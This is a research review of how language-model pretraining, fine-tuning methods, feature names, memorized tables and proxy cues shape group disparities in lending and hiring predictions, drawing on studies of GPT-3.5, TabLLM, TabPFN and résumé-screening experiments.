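The gap is 0.125 after 100 examples, 0.064 after 1,000 and about 0.051 after 10,000. It approaches 0.05 rather than zero because the model learns the disparity in the lender's own data. The numbers are invented, and the formula is only an analogy for fine-tuning. The outcome of real training also depends on the step size, the number of passes through the data and how many people from each group the file contains. The formula always gives a gap between 0.05 and 0.20, but real fine-tuning can produce one above 0.20.

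### GPT-3.5 on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 at each stage, from zero-shot prompting to fine-tuning on the full training set. The figures are now mostly of historical interest, but the comparison with conventional methods is still useful. The table gives the average size of the equal opportunity gap over five runs, ignoring its direction.

| | Adult (sex) | COMPAS (race) | German Credit (sex) |
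|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.483 | 0.334 | 0.028 |
| Zero-shot, protected attribute removed | 0.273 | 0.157 | Not reported |
| 50 examples in the prompt | 0.271 | 0.214 | 0.003 |
| 50 examples with flipped labels | 0.037 | 0.077 | 0.170 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.071 | 0.148 | 0.141 |
| Neural network, no pretraining | 0.123 | 0.201 | 0.064 |

On the Adult dataset, with no examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 correctly identified 84% of the men who earned more than $50,000 but only 36% of the women. Deleting the sex column cut the gap by almost half. Nothing else in the records had changed, so the model must have been using the stated sex. The rest of the gap came through other columns, which still included marital status and relationship. Fine-tuning then narrowed the gap by lowering the men's rate to 61% and raising the women's to within about seven points of it.

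Liu and colleagues write in their abstract that the gaps remain larger than those of conventional methods even after fine-tuning, but in their section on fine-tuning they describe the gaps as comparable and sometimes significantly better. Their figures mostly support the second description. The fine-tuned model had a smaller gap than the neural network on both Adult and COMPAS, and on COMPAS it also had a smaller gap than a random forest (0.199). The abstract's claim of larger gaps does hold for prompting with 50 examples on those two datasets.

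The claim also holds for fine-tuning on German Credit, where the gap was more than twice the neural network's. But that result is hard to interpret, because the gap favoured women, had a standard deviation of 0.088 between runs, and came from a model that was right only 55% to 57% of the time. The dataset also does not record sex reliably.

The COMPAS result is harder to interpret because every record included a "risk" category, such as "Low" or "High", which is the commercial tool's own assessment of the defendant. A model could produce a racial disparity just by following that category, without using any association from pretraining. This can't be the whole explanation, since deleting race while keeping the risk category more than halved GPT-3.5's zero-shot gap. Fine-tuning also lowered the model's accuracy on COMPAS from 66% to about 61%, compared with 66% to 67% for the conventional methods.

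Liu and colleagues also reversed the labels of the 50 examples in the prompt. On Adult this nearly closed the gap, which they take as further evidence that the bias comes from the model itself. The evidence is weak, because reversed labels teach the model wrong answers. Accuracy fell from 90% to 68% for women and from 78% to 61% for men, compared with correctly labelled examples. On German Credit the gap grew from 0.003 to 0.170, although the researchers describe it as shrinking on all three datasets.

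Another attempted remedy was to repeat records from the smaller group before fine-tuning. On the Adult dataset, the fine-tuned model then correctly identified 48% of high-earning women and 70% of high-earning men, a gap about three times as large as without the repeats. Repeating women's records at random gives the model more records of women to train on but leaves the share of high earners among them unchanged.

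### Biases planted before fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues could not change how OpenAI had pretrained GPT-3.5, so they had no version without the bias to compare it with. Researchers who study image models have made that comparison by introducing a bias themselves.

*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* describes a network pretrained on a large image collection in which some of the dog pictures had a small yellow square added. The network was then fine-tuned on other tasks, using pictures without the square. Adding the square to a test picture still caused more mistakes than it did in a network pretrained without the square. The effect was weaker when fine-tuning changed all the layers than when it changed only the last one.

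Next, they scattered the square at random through the fine-tuning pictures, so that it no longer predicted anything. This removed the bias when they trained all the layers, but not when they trained only the last one. A lender who trains a simple classifier on a language model's frozen embeddings also trains only the last step, so balanced loan data might not remove a bias there either.

The researchers found similar results with a more realistic bias. They trained a network to tell old faces from young ones, using a collection with too many old men and young women. They then fine-tuned it on equal numbers of old and young women, with no men. The network still tended to label men as old, even when fine-tuning changed every layer. Adding equal numbers of old and young men to the fine-tuning data did not remove the bias when they retrained only the last layer.

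Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, were more optimistic. They trained one network to tell men from women, and three others to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned every layer of all four networks to recognise 11 other attributes in photographs of celebrities, using 1,024 pictures for each attribute. They measured bias as the difference in false-positive rates between women and men.

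For seven of the 11 attributes, the network trained on gender ended up no more biased than the most biased of the other three. For earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes, it was more biased than all three. The pretrained bias mattered more when an attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data, and when it was harder to recognise than gender.

The difference between the networks shrank with more data, disappearing at around 512 pictures for earrings and around 4,096 for bags under the eyes. In the weighted average, the same pretraining counted for several times as many examples on one task as on another, so a lender can't assume that any fixed number of loans will overwrite a pretrained bias.

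Modest changes to the fine-tuning data also helped. In one experiment with a widely used pretrained network, women made up 20% of the people in that data with bags under their eyes. Raising their share to 30% cut the difference in false-positive rates from 0.46 to 0.27 with no loss of accuracy. Raising it to 40% cut the difference to 0.05, while the ROC-AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.85.

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that the earlier study found more persistent bias because it froze most of the network. Freezing explains only part of the difference, because some of the planted biases survived even when every layer could change. The content of the fine-tuning data probably matters too. Fine-tuning on photographs of both men and women can correct an association between gender and another attribute, but photographs of women alone contain no evidence about men. Similarly, Steed and colleagues' pretrained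 text model kept its pattern of bias after they deleted every identity term from the fine-tuning data. Most loan files cover many men and women but may cover very few people of a particular nationality.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data between models

Another way to separate the two sources of bias is to fine-tune different pretrained models on the same data. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, did this with two language models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. The models' developers had already released versions tuned to follow instructions, each trained on a different instruction dataset. The researchers fine-tuned each model on both datasets, three times per dataset.

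The researchers studied 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. In the framing effect, for example, a model prefers a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing. For each bias, the researchers compared a model's answers to two questions, one neutral and one with a detail designed to trigger the bias. The difference gave a score from −1 to 1, so each model had a list of 32 scores.

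Models with the same pretraining had more similar lists than models with the same instruction data. The researchers measured this with the silhouette score, which is close to 1 when groups are compact and well separated and close to 0 when they overlap. The score was 0.104 when they grouped the models by pretraining, 0.028 by instruction data and 0.014 at random. Even 0.104 indicates a lot of overlap.

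The experiment also suggests that testing a model only before adapting it can miss biases that appear later. On three of the biases, the pretrained OLMo had scores between 0.00 and 0.04, which suggests almost no bias. After its original instruction tuning, the scores were −0.13, −0.32 and 0.53. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves tendencies that show up in a model's answers only after further training. If social biases behave the same way, a clean result on an intrinsic test of the pretrained model may be weak evidence that the adapted model will be unbiased.

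OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as pretraining, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of the two. The researchers also used LoRA, which keeps the original weights and might favour the influence of pretraining, but they found the same grouping in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned. The biggest limitation for lending is that the experiment used general instructions, which contain little evidence about any particular bias, whereas a loan file contains thousands of outcomes that can directly contradict an association.

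### Resetting the pretrained layers

Fadlon and Bar (2026), in *How Much Pretraining Does Structured Data Need?*, tested how much a language model's pretrained layers help with tables. They took two models of about a billion parameters each, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and replaced the weights in some or all of the layers with random numbers. They then fine-tuned the models on five tabular datasets, including Adult and German Credit, and on three text datasets for comparison.

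With all the training data, the fully reset models did about as well on the tabular datasets as the pretrained ones. Keeping just the first one or two pretrained layers was usually enough to match the complete model. On the text datasets, the reset models did much worse, and each additional pretrained layer usually improved the results.

On tables, pretraining helped most with 128 to 512 labelled examples. With 32 examples, models with and without pretraining both did poorly, and from about 1,024 examples the difference between them was small. This fits the idea that pretraining gradually loses influence as labelled examples increase, although the result concerns useful knowledge and not bias.

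Fadlon and Bar measured ROC-AUC and did not compare men with women. A model that no longer needs its pretrained layers may still contain the associations stored in them. Fadlon and Bar also kept the pretrained word embeddings, which can carry stereotypes too. Still, researchers could use their method to measure bias transfer in lending by fine-tuning the pretrained and reset versions on the same loans and comparing the gaps between men and women, as Steed and colleagues did with biographies.

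### Does LoRA leave more bias than full fine-tuning?

LoRA trains only a small addition to each weight matrix, so it may leave more of the pretrained model's behaviour in place than full fine-tuning does. The addition's rank, which is the number of columns in the matrix B, limits how complex it can be. Two studies from 2024 tested whether this limit affects bias and reached different conclusions.

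In *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs*, Das, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) tried to remove toxic and stereotyped language from two models, Llama 2 7B and OPT 1.3B. They collected harmful sentences that the models had written about gender and sexual orientation, and fine-tuned the models on harmless replacements. Full fine-tuning removed most of the harmful output. LoRA left most of it in place at low ranks and removed more at higher ranks.

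Another experiment used models trained to classify film reviews and other short texts as positive or negative. Its groups were a majority and a minority created by removing part of the data, not demographic groups. When the groups in one dataset were equal in size, GPT-2 had an accuracy gap of 17.4 points with rank-2 LoRA and 8.8 points with full fine-tuning. For the larger OPT 1.3B, the gaps were 6.9 and 7.4 points, so LoRA did not widen the gap.

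Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, found that LoRA was less fair than full fine-tuning in some cases and equally fair or fairer in others, with no consistent disadvantage. They compared the two methods on hate speech detection, face classification, translation and text about customer reviews, using two language models and two image models. With a small image model, LoRA did worse for some racial groups, but the difference disappeared with a stronger model. Changing LoRA's rank had little effect on fairness.

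Das and colleagues tested whether LoRA could learn enough from fine-tuning data designed to remove a particular behaviour. Ding and colleagues instead chose tasks that do not teach a model to be fair, and made sure that LoRA could match full fine-tuning on overall performance. A lender that trains on ordinary repayment records is closer to the situation Ding and colleagues studied. A lender that fine-tunes a model specifically to remove a bias has more reason to worry about using a low LoRA rank.

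Das and colleagues also ran most of their experiments only once. They trained the toxicity models for a single pass through the data, so their low-rank models may simply have needed more training. Ladhak and colleagues found some evidence in the opposite direction, as their summarization model made fewer errors about nationality when they trained small added modules instead of all the weights. None of these experiments used tabular data, so they don't show which method is safer for a loan model.

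Anyone who compares the fine-tuning methods on loans will need to check whether a model favors one answer regardless of the question. Ding and colleagues found this problem when they asked fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 yes-or-no questions about the gender of people who had written reviews. The fully fine-tuned model answered "Yes" more than 99% of the time, and the LoRA model preferred "No" 99% of the time. Rewording the question so that "yes" meant the opposite did not change this. A loan model with such a preference would approve or refuse nearly everyone, so a small gap between groups would be weak evidence of fairness.

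### Disparities without any language pretraining

TabPFN is a useful comparison because it was pretrained on artificial tables. *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji, 2025) explains that a computer generates the training tables for TabPFN and a similar model, TabICL, from random networks of causes and effects. To make predictions for a new table, each model takes in the labelled and unlabelled rows together and fills in the missing labels, without changing its weights. The artificial columns don't represent anything like sex or race, so the models can't learn stereotypes about women or any other group from them.

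TabPFN still produces unequal predictions. In *Do Foundation Models Learn Fair Representations?*, Schiffman compared it with three conventional methods on the Adult dataset. TabPFN's equal opportunity gap was 0.099, while the others ranged from 0.084 for CatBoost to 0.102 for logistic regression. The differences were not statistically significant. On the German Credit dataset, TabPFN's gap was 0.075, again within the range of the conventional methods (0.053 to 0.077).

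After fine-tuning, GPT-3.5's gap on Adult was 0.071, no larger than the gaps for methods that were not trained on any text. The two studies prepared the data differently, so small differences between their results mean little. GPT-3.5's zero-shot gap of 0.483 is far larger than any of these and is much stronger evidence of an effect from pretraining.

A larger study confirms that disparities don't depend on language. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) created 120 tests from US census data by combining five prediction tasks, such as income and employment, with three protected attributes and eight states. Newer versions of TabPFN and TabICL were the most accurate on average, but also among the least fair. Conventional methods were less accurate and similarly unfair. TabPFN and TabICL were not given the protected attribute of the people whose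 outcomes they predicted, so the disparities must have come through other columns.

Pretraining can affect fairness even when it involves no text. Kenfack and colleagues pretrained a new model on artificial tables. In each table, they picked one column at random to act as the protected attribute, and trained the model to predict the outcome while making that column hard to recover from its internal representation. The new model's fairness gaps were 32% to 75% smaller than those of the strongest existing model of this type, but its accuracy was 2% to 11% lower.

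## How feature names bring pretrained associations into a prediction

A gradient-boosted tree model processes the sex column of a loan file as a list of zeros and ones. Renaming the column has no effect on the model, because the method never uses the label. If the model treats women differently, the cause lies in the file's rows and outcomes. A language model, however, processes the words "sex: female" along with nearby words such as "credit risk". It can apply whatever its training text linked to those words, even without any data on loan repayment.

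The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and every layer updates that list by mixing in information from other tokens. By the last layer, the position after "Answer:" combines information from the whole record and the instruction, and the model converts it into probabilities for "good" and "bad". Pretraining set the weights that control this mixing, so useful background knowledge and stereotypes both enter the prediction through them. The weights let the model treat 18 differently after "Duration in months" than after "Age", and they also let "female" shift the probability of "good".

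### One applicant, three sets of names

Researchers test how much a model depends on feature names by changing the names and keeping the data the same. The table shows three versions of part of one German Credit application.

| Real names | Masked names | Permuted names |
|---|---|---|
| Sex: female | feature_001: female | Housing: female |
| Housing: own | feature_002: own | Purpose: own |
| Purpose: radio/TV | feature_003: radio/TV | Duration in months: radio/TV |
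| Duration in months: 18 | feature_004: 18 | Sex: 18 |

Masking replaces each feature name with a meaningless identifier. Permuting keeps the real names but attaches them to the wrong columns, in the same way for every applicant. A boosted tree would make identical predictions from the original, masked and permuted versions.

With the feature names masked, the model can't interpret the number 18, at least until it has some labelled examples, but "feature_001: female" still reveals the applicant's sex. Hiding that would require replacing the value with a code too, as in "feature_001: 1". Many real tables already store sex as a code, and in those tables only the column name shows what the 1 means.

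### TabLLM and the first tests of column names

An early and influential test of this kind, *TabLLM* (Hegselmann, Buendia and colleagues, 2022), used T0, an 11-billion-parameter model from 2021, on nine public tables, including Adult and German Credit. It tested the model without labelled examples and after fine-tuning a small set of added weights on up to 512. Besides the real and permuted names, it tested giving the values without names and permuting the values within each column, so that every "Doctorate" might become "Preschool". The figures below are ROC-AUC, where guessing scores 0.5.

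| Labelled examples | 0 | 4 | 32 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, real names | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Adult, values only | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Adult, permuted names | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Adult, permuted values | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| German Credit, real names | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| German Credit, values only | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| German Credit, permuted names | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

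On the Adult dataset, wrong feature names lowered the model's score by 0.14 when it had no labels and by 0.01 when it had 32. With permuted values, the score was 0.26, far below guessing. The model ranked high earners below low earners, which suggests that it applied sensible ideas about education and jobs to values that no longer had their usual meanings. With 512 labels, it had largely unlearned those ideas.

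On German Credit, by contrast, when the model had no labels, it did better with no feature names than with the correct ones. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the names supply useful knowledge about credit.

The wording of a term seems to matter little as long as its meaning stays the same. Hegselmann and colleagues also used insurance records to predict which patients over 70 were near the end of life. When they replaced the standard names of medical conditions with other official terms, everyday language or medical jargon, the zero-shot ROC-AUC stayed between 0.66 and 0.68.

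Hegselmann and colleagues then looked for the associations behind their model's zero-shot predictions by fitting a logistic regression to its outputs. Among more than 14,000 features, being male was one of the five that raised the predicted risk most, with a weight of 0.44, and being female was one of the five that lowered it most. The direction matches the data, where men had 1.23 times the risk of women. But the weight on being male was close to the 0.53 for coronary atherosclerosis, which was associated with 2.10 times the risk. The comparison is rough because the regression weighs all the features together, while the relative risks take each one alone. Still, it shows that sex played a substantial role in the predictions before the model was given any patient's outcome.

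### Do the right names help, or do the wrong ones mislead?

A drop in accuracy after permuting the names has two possible causes. The right names may have been helping, or the wrong names may be misleading the model. Sheem, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, separate the two by adding the masked version as a reference point. If Q is the model's performance, they define:

- Content sensitivity = Q(real names) − Q(permuted names)
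- Predictive utility = Q(real names) − Q(masked names)

Subtracting one from the other leaves Q(masked names) − Q(permuted names), which is the harm that misleading names do compared with meaningless ones.

The reference has to remove the meaning of the names and leave everything else as it was, including the values, the order and number of the columns, the layout, the model and the training procedure. Giving the values alone fails this requirement, because it also removes the "name: value" layout that the model is used to. Sheem and colleagues therefore reran the TabLLM experiment with identifiers such as "feature_001". Their rerun came within 0.015 of the published figure for 21 of 27 averages. These are the zero-shot results, as differences in ROC-AUC:

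| | Content sensitivity | Predictive utility | Harm from permuted names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of nine tables | +0.112 | +0.088 | +0.024 |
| Adult | +0.139 | +0.074 | +0.066 |
| German Credit | +0.066 | −0.003 | +0.069 |
| Bank | −0.032 | +0.089 | −0.121 |

On average, most of the sensitivity to feature names reflects a real benefit from the correct names, but on German Credit none of it does. Misleading names made the predictions worse there, while the correct names gave no measurable benefit over "feature_001" (95% confidence interval −0.047 to +0.039). Someone who had run only the permuted version could easily have concluded that the model's knowledge of credit was improving its predictions.

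Bank, a table of bank customers, shows the opposite pattern. Wrong names did slightly better there than the right ones and much better than masked ones, so masked names may be less neutral than they look. Sheem and colleagues tested this by shuffling the identifiers among the columns in 24 ways. The average benefit across the nine tables stayed positive, between 0.088 and 0.124, but on German Credit the benefit ranged from −0.040 to +0.045. Calling the columns "Field A", "Field B" and so on lowered the average to 0.072. A single masked run is therefore weak evidence for any small effect, and the same would be true in a study of bias.

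Mistaking sensitivity for benefit appears to be common. Of the 25 published comparisons that Sheem and colleagues examined in nine studies, 18 explicitly claimed that some piece of meaning improved prediction. Only one of those 18 had a control that clearly isolated the improvement. Eleven had no such control, and six were described too thinly to judge.

### Why a name with no benefit can still change who gets a loan

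The German Credit result doesn't show that the names are harmless there, because ROC-AUC measures how well a model ranks people overall, and two very different rankings can have the same score. Suppose four people apply for a loan, and only one man and one woman would repay it. A model ranks the applicants from best risk to worst, and the lender approves the top two.

| Rank | With real names | With masked names |
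|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man who would repay | Man who would repay |
| 2 | Man who would default | Woman who would default |
| 3 | Woman who would repay | Woman who would repay |
| 4 | Woman who would default | Man who would default |

The ranking made with real feature names and the one made with masked names each place the applicant who would repay above the one who would default in three of the four possible pairs. Both have a ROC-AUC of 0.75, so the predictive utility of the names is zero. However, the lender approves both men and neither woman when it uses the real names, a demographic parity gap of 1, and one man and one woman when the names are masked, a gap of 0.

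The example is invented and extreme, but the problem is general. An association with the word "sex" can move women down the ranking without making the ranking worse on average. Content sensitivity is in one respect the more relevant of the two measures for studying bias, because it shows whether the words affect the output at all, but neither measure shows who moves up or down the ranking.

### How labelled examples take over from the names

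A model fine-tuned on enough loans can learn that high values of "feature_004" go with default, without knowing that the column records the length of the loan. Sheem and colleagues fine-tuned T0 with real and masked names and measured how much the real names still helped, on average, across the nine tables.

| Labelled examples | Predictive utility | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.088 | 0.034 to 0.153 |
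| 4 | +0.073 | 0.012 to 0.144 |
| 32 | +0.035 | 0.017 to 0.054 |
| 512 | +0.007 | 0.003 to 0.011 |

The average benefit had almost gone by 512 examples under all 24 ways of assigning the identifiers. Seven of the nine tables had a smaller benefit at 512 examples than at zero, but only two showed a decline at every step. The average agrees fairly well with Fadlon and Bar's finding that pretrained layers stop mattering much for tables at around 1,000 labels, although they reset the weights and did not change the feature names.

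The benefit can shrink while the gap between men and women remains. If the file contains a disparity, the model can learn it whether the feature names are real or masked, and both versions may end up with similar gaps well above zero.

### Masked names with newer models and tables

T0 and the nine tables are several years old. In *From Prompts to Trees*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared original and masked feature names on six newer tables, using DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen2.5 72B without labelled examples. Masking lowered accuracy in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and table, and the average drop across all 24 was 20.14 percentage points. On a synthetic table of loans from 2025, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell from 68.0% to 52.5% and Qwen2.5's from 70.5% to 34.0%.

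These drops probably overstate how much the feature names matter. Qiu and colleagues also masked the answers, changing "yes" and "no" to "Class 1" and "Class 0", and left the task description out of the masked prompts. Without examples, such a prompt doesn't show which class is which. On a table of brain tumours with two possible grades, DeepSeek-V3 fell from 89% to 34%. Swapping its two answers would have given 66%, so more than half of the fall could come from confusing the labels rather than from losing the feature names. Sheem and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the question and its permitted answers readable.

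The experiment shows that models much newer than T0 still depend heavily on the words around the numbers. It measures only accuracy, so it can't show whether the drop was larger for some groups of people than for others.

### Memorized tables as a rival explanation

Real names might also help because the model may recognize a public table such as Adult or German Credit. Column names such as "capital gain" and "fnlwgt" (a survey weight in Adult) could prompt the model to recall what it learned from that file. Masking the names would then lower accuracy even if the model had no general associations with sex, jobs or credit. A lender's private file would contain no such cues, so the result would not carry over to it.

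Qiu and colleagues chose newer tables partly to address the possibility that models had memorized the records. Two of the six tables came out in July 2025, after the newest model they tested, and two consist of synthetic records generated for competitions that year. Averaging their published figures gives a fall of 19.3 points on these four tables and 21.7 on the two older ones. Memorized records therefore can't explain most of the effect. The newer tables don't rule out memorization completely, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, and a synthetic table can also imitate an older public one.

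Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, tested for memorization directly. They used four tests, all based on the file in which a table is usually published:

- Header test: given the first rows of the file, the model must continue with the next ones, word for word.
- Row completion test: given several consecutive rows from a random place in the file, it must produce the next row exactly.
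- Feature completion test: given a row without one nearly unique value, such as a passenger's name, it must fill in that value.
- First token test: given several consecutive rows, it must produce the first token of the next one more often than it would by always choosing the most common.

Passing the test is strong evidence of memorization, because a model can't reproduce random values that weren't in its training data, but failing is much weaker evidence against it, because the prompt may not have elicited rows the model had stored.

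GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 passed the header test on Adult and failed the other three tests. They had memorized the top of the file but showed no sign of knowing random rows from further down. Llama 3.1 405B and several other open models showed the same pattern on the two tests that Bordt and colleagues gave them. This is probably because programmers often print the first few rows of a table in tutorials and notebooks, so those rows appear online many times. On the smaller Titanic passenger list, both GPT models could also reproduce random rows.

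A model can also learn the patterns in a table without memorizing most of its rows. In an earlier paper, also titled *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and Caruana (2024) asked the two models to generate new rows of Adult from the dataset's name and column names alone. None of GPT-3.5's rows was an exact copy. On average, they matched their closest real row on 13.3 of 15 columns, only slightly more than the 12.7 on which a real row matches its nearest neighbour. The models had also learned how the columns relate to one another.

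Liu and colleagues found a large gap between men and women in GPT-3.5's zero-shot predictions on Adult. The model may have learned this gap from general writing about men, women and money, or from Adult itself, which reflects the relation between sex and income in 1994. Both are effects of pretraining, but only an association from general writing would be likely to reappear when the model scores a bank's own customers.

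Comparing Adult with a newer table helps to judge how much memory contributes. Bordt, Nori and colleagues used ACS Income, which closely resembles Adult but draws on a 2022 US census survey. The memorization tests found no trace of ACS Income in either model. The researchers put 20 labelled examples in the prompt and presented both tables in four formats. The figures show accuracy.

| | Adult, GPT-3.5 | Adult, GPT-4 | ACS Income, GPT-3.5 | ACS Income, GPT-4 |
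|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Some digits slightly altered | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Names and values reworded | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Names removed, values coded | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

Rewording keeps the meaning but makes the table harder to recognize. It lowered scores by two or three points on Adult and at most one on ACS Income, which may be a small effect of memorization. Removing the meaning lowered scores on ACS Income, a table neither model appears to have memorized, by 19 points for GPT-3.5 and 21 for GPT-4. The models were therefore using the words to draw on knowledge beyond the table. Removing the meaning also turned "female" into a number and rescaled the numerical columns, so the drop can't be attributed to the column names alone.

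### An experiment that would measure the effect on group gaps

Together, these five papers show that models use feature names to draw on pretrained knowledge, and that this improves accuracy less as the number of labeled examples grows. None of them compares approval rates or error rates between groups. A fairly simple experiment could test whether the names also widen the gap between men and women.

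A researcher would fine-tune the same model on the same loans with real, masked and permuted names, and repeat this with, say, 0, 32, 512 and 4,096 labelled examples. Each version would then make predictions for the same test applicants. For every number of examples n, the effect of the names on the disparity would be:

name effect(n) = gap with real names − gap with masked names

The gap could be the demographic parity gap or the equal opportunity gap. All versions would need to store sex as a code, because the word "female" would reveal what the feature is even if its name were masked.

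If pretrained associations with the names cause much of the disparity, the effect of the names should be large when the model has no labeled examples and shrink as examples are added. If the gaps with and without the names instead start close together and grow together, the disparity comes mainly from the lender's own data. Masking every name would measure the combined effect of "sex" and indirect signals such as "marital status", while masking only the name of the sex column would isolate the effect of that word.

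The permuted version allows a sharper test. German Credit has a column for whether the applicant has a telephone, which takes two values, as a coded sex column does. A researcher can swap the two columns' names, so that "sex: 1" describes a telephone. If changing that value from 1 to 2 lowers the applicant's score as it did when the column recorded sex, the model is responding to the name rather than the data. With no labelled examples, this should happen almost by definition, because only the name tells the model what the column means. It is more informative to measure how many labelled examples the model needs before the penalty moves back to the column that records the applicant's sex.

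Liu and colleagues deleted the sex column, which removes the information along with its name. Deletion can't replace this experiment, because a column with a masked name can still affect the prediction through whatever the model learns from the labels.

The 24 sets of identifiers gave noticeably different results on the same table, so the researcher would need to test several sets, with several training runs for each. The loans should come from a file published after the model's training data ends, so that memorized records don't affect the comparison. The German Credit dataset is too small, and records sex too unreliably, to use for the main results.

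## How stated attributes, names, proxies and surrounding context signal a person's group

After Liu and colleagues deleted the sex column from the Adult dataset, GPT-3.5 could still infer a person's sex from other columns. A record can signal a person's group in several ways, and a lender who wants to remove every signal has to edit the record differently for each kind.

| Signal | Example | What the lender would have to remove |
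|---|---|---|
| Stated attribute | "Sex: female" | One column |
| First name | "Name: Lakisha" | The name column, and names in any free text |
| Proxy | "Relationship: wife" | Every column that correlates with the group |
| Cultural marker | "Volunteering: mosque weekend classes" | Whole sentences, some of them relevant to the decision |

Deleting the protected column, which researchers call fairness through unawareness, removes only the stated attribute. It fails if the relationship column contains "wife", which identifies a woman as reliably as "sex: female" does. Other proxies are less exact. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives the example of location, which can stand in for a demographic group even when nobody intends it.

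### Why a language model can use weaker cues

Conventional models use proxies too. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) points out that an algorithm could recover a person's gender from their name and then exploit correlations in its training data. But it needs enough training data with names in it to do that. If only one of the 1,000 borrowers in a lender's file is called Lakisha, boosted trees can learn almost nothing from that name. They can learn nothing from the name Tamika if no borrower in the file has it.

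A language model's training text mentions many people by name, often in similar contexts. The model can therefore link a new applicant's name to a group, and to whatever it associates with that group, without any labelled loan data. It can do the same with a sport, a school or a turn of phrase. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) argues that fairness through unawareness is impossible for language models by design, partly because they readily infer an author's age, location and gender from ordinary text.

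Several weak cues can also combine into a strong signal. Suppose half of all applicants are women, and that four details in an application are each twice as common among women as among men. An applicant with one such detail is 67% likely to be a woman. If the details occur independently within each sex, an applicant with all four is 94% likely to be a woman (odds of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 to 1). Boosted trees can combine cues as well, but they have to learn from the lender's own records what the combination predicts.

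### Markers in anonymized résumés

Employers sometimes remove names from résumés to prevent discrimination. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested how much the remaining text reveals. They collected 100 job descriptions in Singapore, generated a résumé for each, and added a short section listing languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested a man or a woman who was Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian. Some of the Indian women's résumés mentioned Bharatanatyam dance, and some of the Chinese men's mentioned a robotics club. They made five versions of each résumé for each of the eight groups, or 4,000 in total, plus 100 without the added section.

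The models identified the intended group almost every time. Their F1 scores, which count both missed cases and false alarms against a maximum of 1, were at least 0.92 for ethnicity and 0.91 for gender. For Gemini 3 Flash, the list of languages was enough to identify ethnicity, but identifying gender took several cues together. The gender score was 0.47 with languages alone, 0.77 with activities added, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies.

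Eighteen models then judged the candidates. In one test, they compared each marked résumé with the unmarked one for the same job. Averaged across models, the win rates of the most and least successful groups differed by 6.5 percentage points. In another test, the models scored each résumé from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group received the top score for a job. The average gap was 6.3 percentage points. Chinese men did best overall, and Indian and Malay candidates tended to do worst. In the scoring test, men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups.

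Some of the markers could be relevant to the job, since a robotics club may suggest technical skill. Tan and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with four models and résumés that differed only in the languages listed. The Chinese version won most often with all four models, but the gap between the best and worst groups ranged from 0.8 points for Mistral Small 3.2 to 13.3 for GPT-5 mini. Even this test doesn't completely isolate ethnicity, because about three-quarters of Singapore's population is Chinese and an employer might value Mandarin without requiring it.

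Removing the languages from the résumés would not make them anonymous either. Chen and Xiao (*Beyond the Name*, 2026) listed the same languages on 620 résumés for Australian jobs and varied only the text about community work, activities and interests. Nine open-weight models identified the intended ethnic background 76% of the time on average. They were always right with the most explicit cues, but their success rates ranged from 9% to 69% with the faintest.

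The same cues barely affected the models' scores, which differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100 between minority candidates and their Anglo counterparts. A model can therefore recognize someone's background without using it, as in the Chilean surname experiment. However, Chen and Xiao's candidates met every mandatory requirement, and most of the models shortlisted all of them, so those models' decisions could not reveal a difference between groups. Tan and colleagues, by contrast, gave their candidates deliberate weaknesses.

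The form of the question also affects the measured disparity. When Chen and Xiao made the models choose between two candidates, the results implied that one group's selection rate was 0.39 times the other's. The disparity disappeared when the models could declare a tie. Tan and colleagues allowed ties and still found gaps, so a forced choice can't explain their result.

### When instructions to be fair stop working

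In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether an instruction to ignore race and gender still works when the prompt resembles a real hiring task. They took just over 100 real résumés from information technology workers and made versions that differed only in signals of race and gender, such as the name. Each prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination.

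With a bare prompt, the warnings kept differences in interview rates to about two percentage points at most. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. Mistral Small 24B's racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these commercial models to reason briefly before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The largest gap across the experiments was 12 points.

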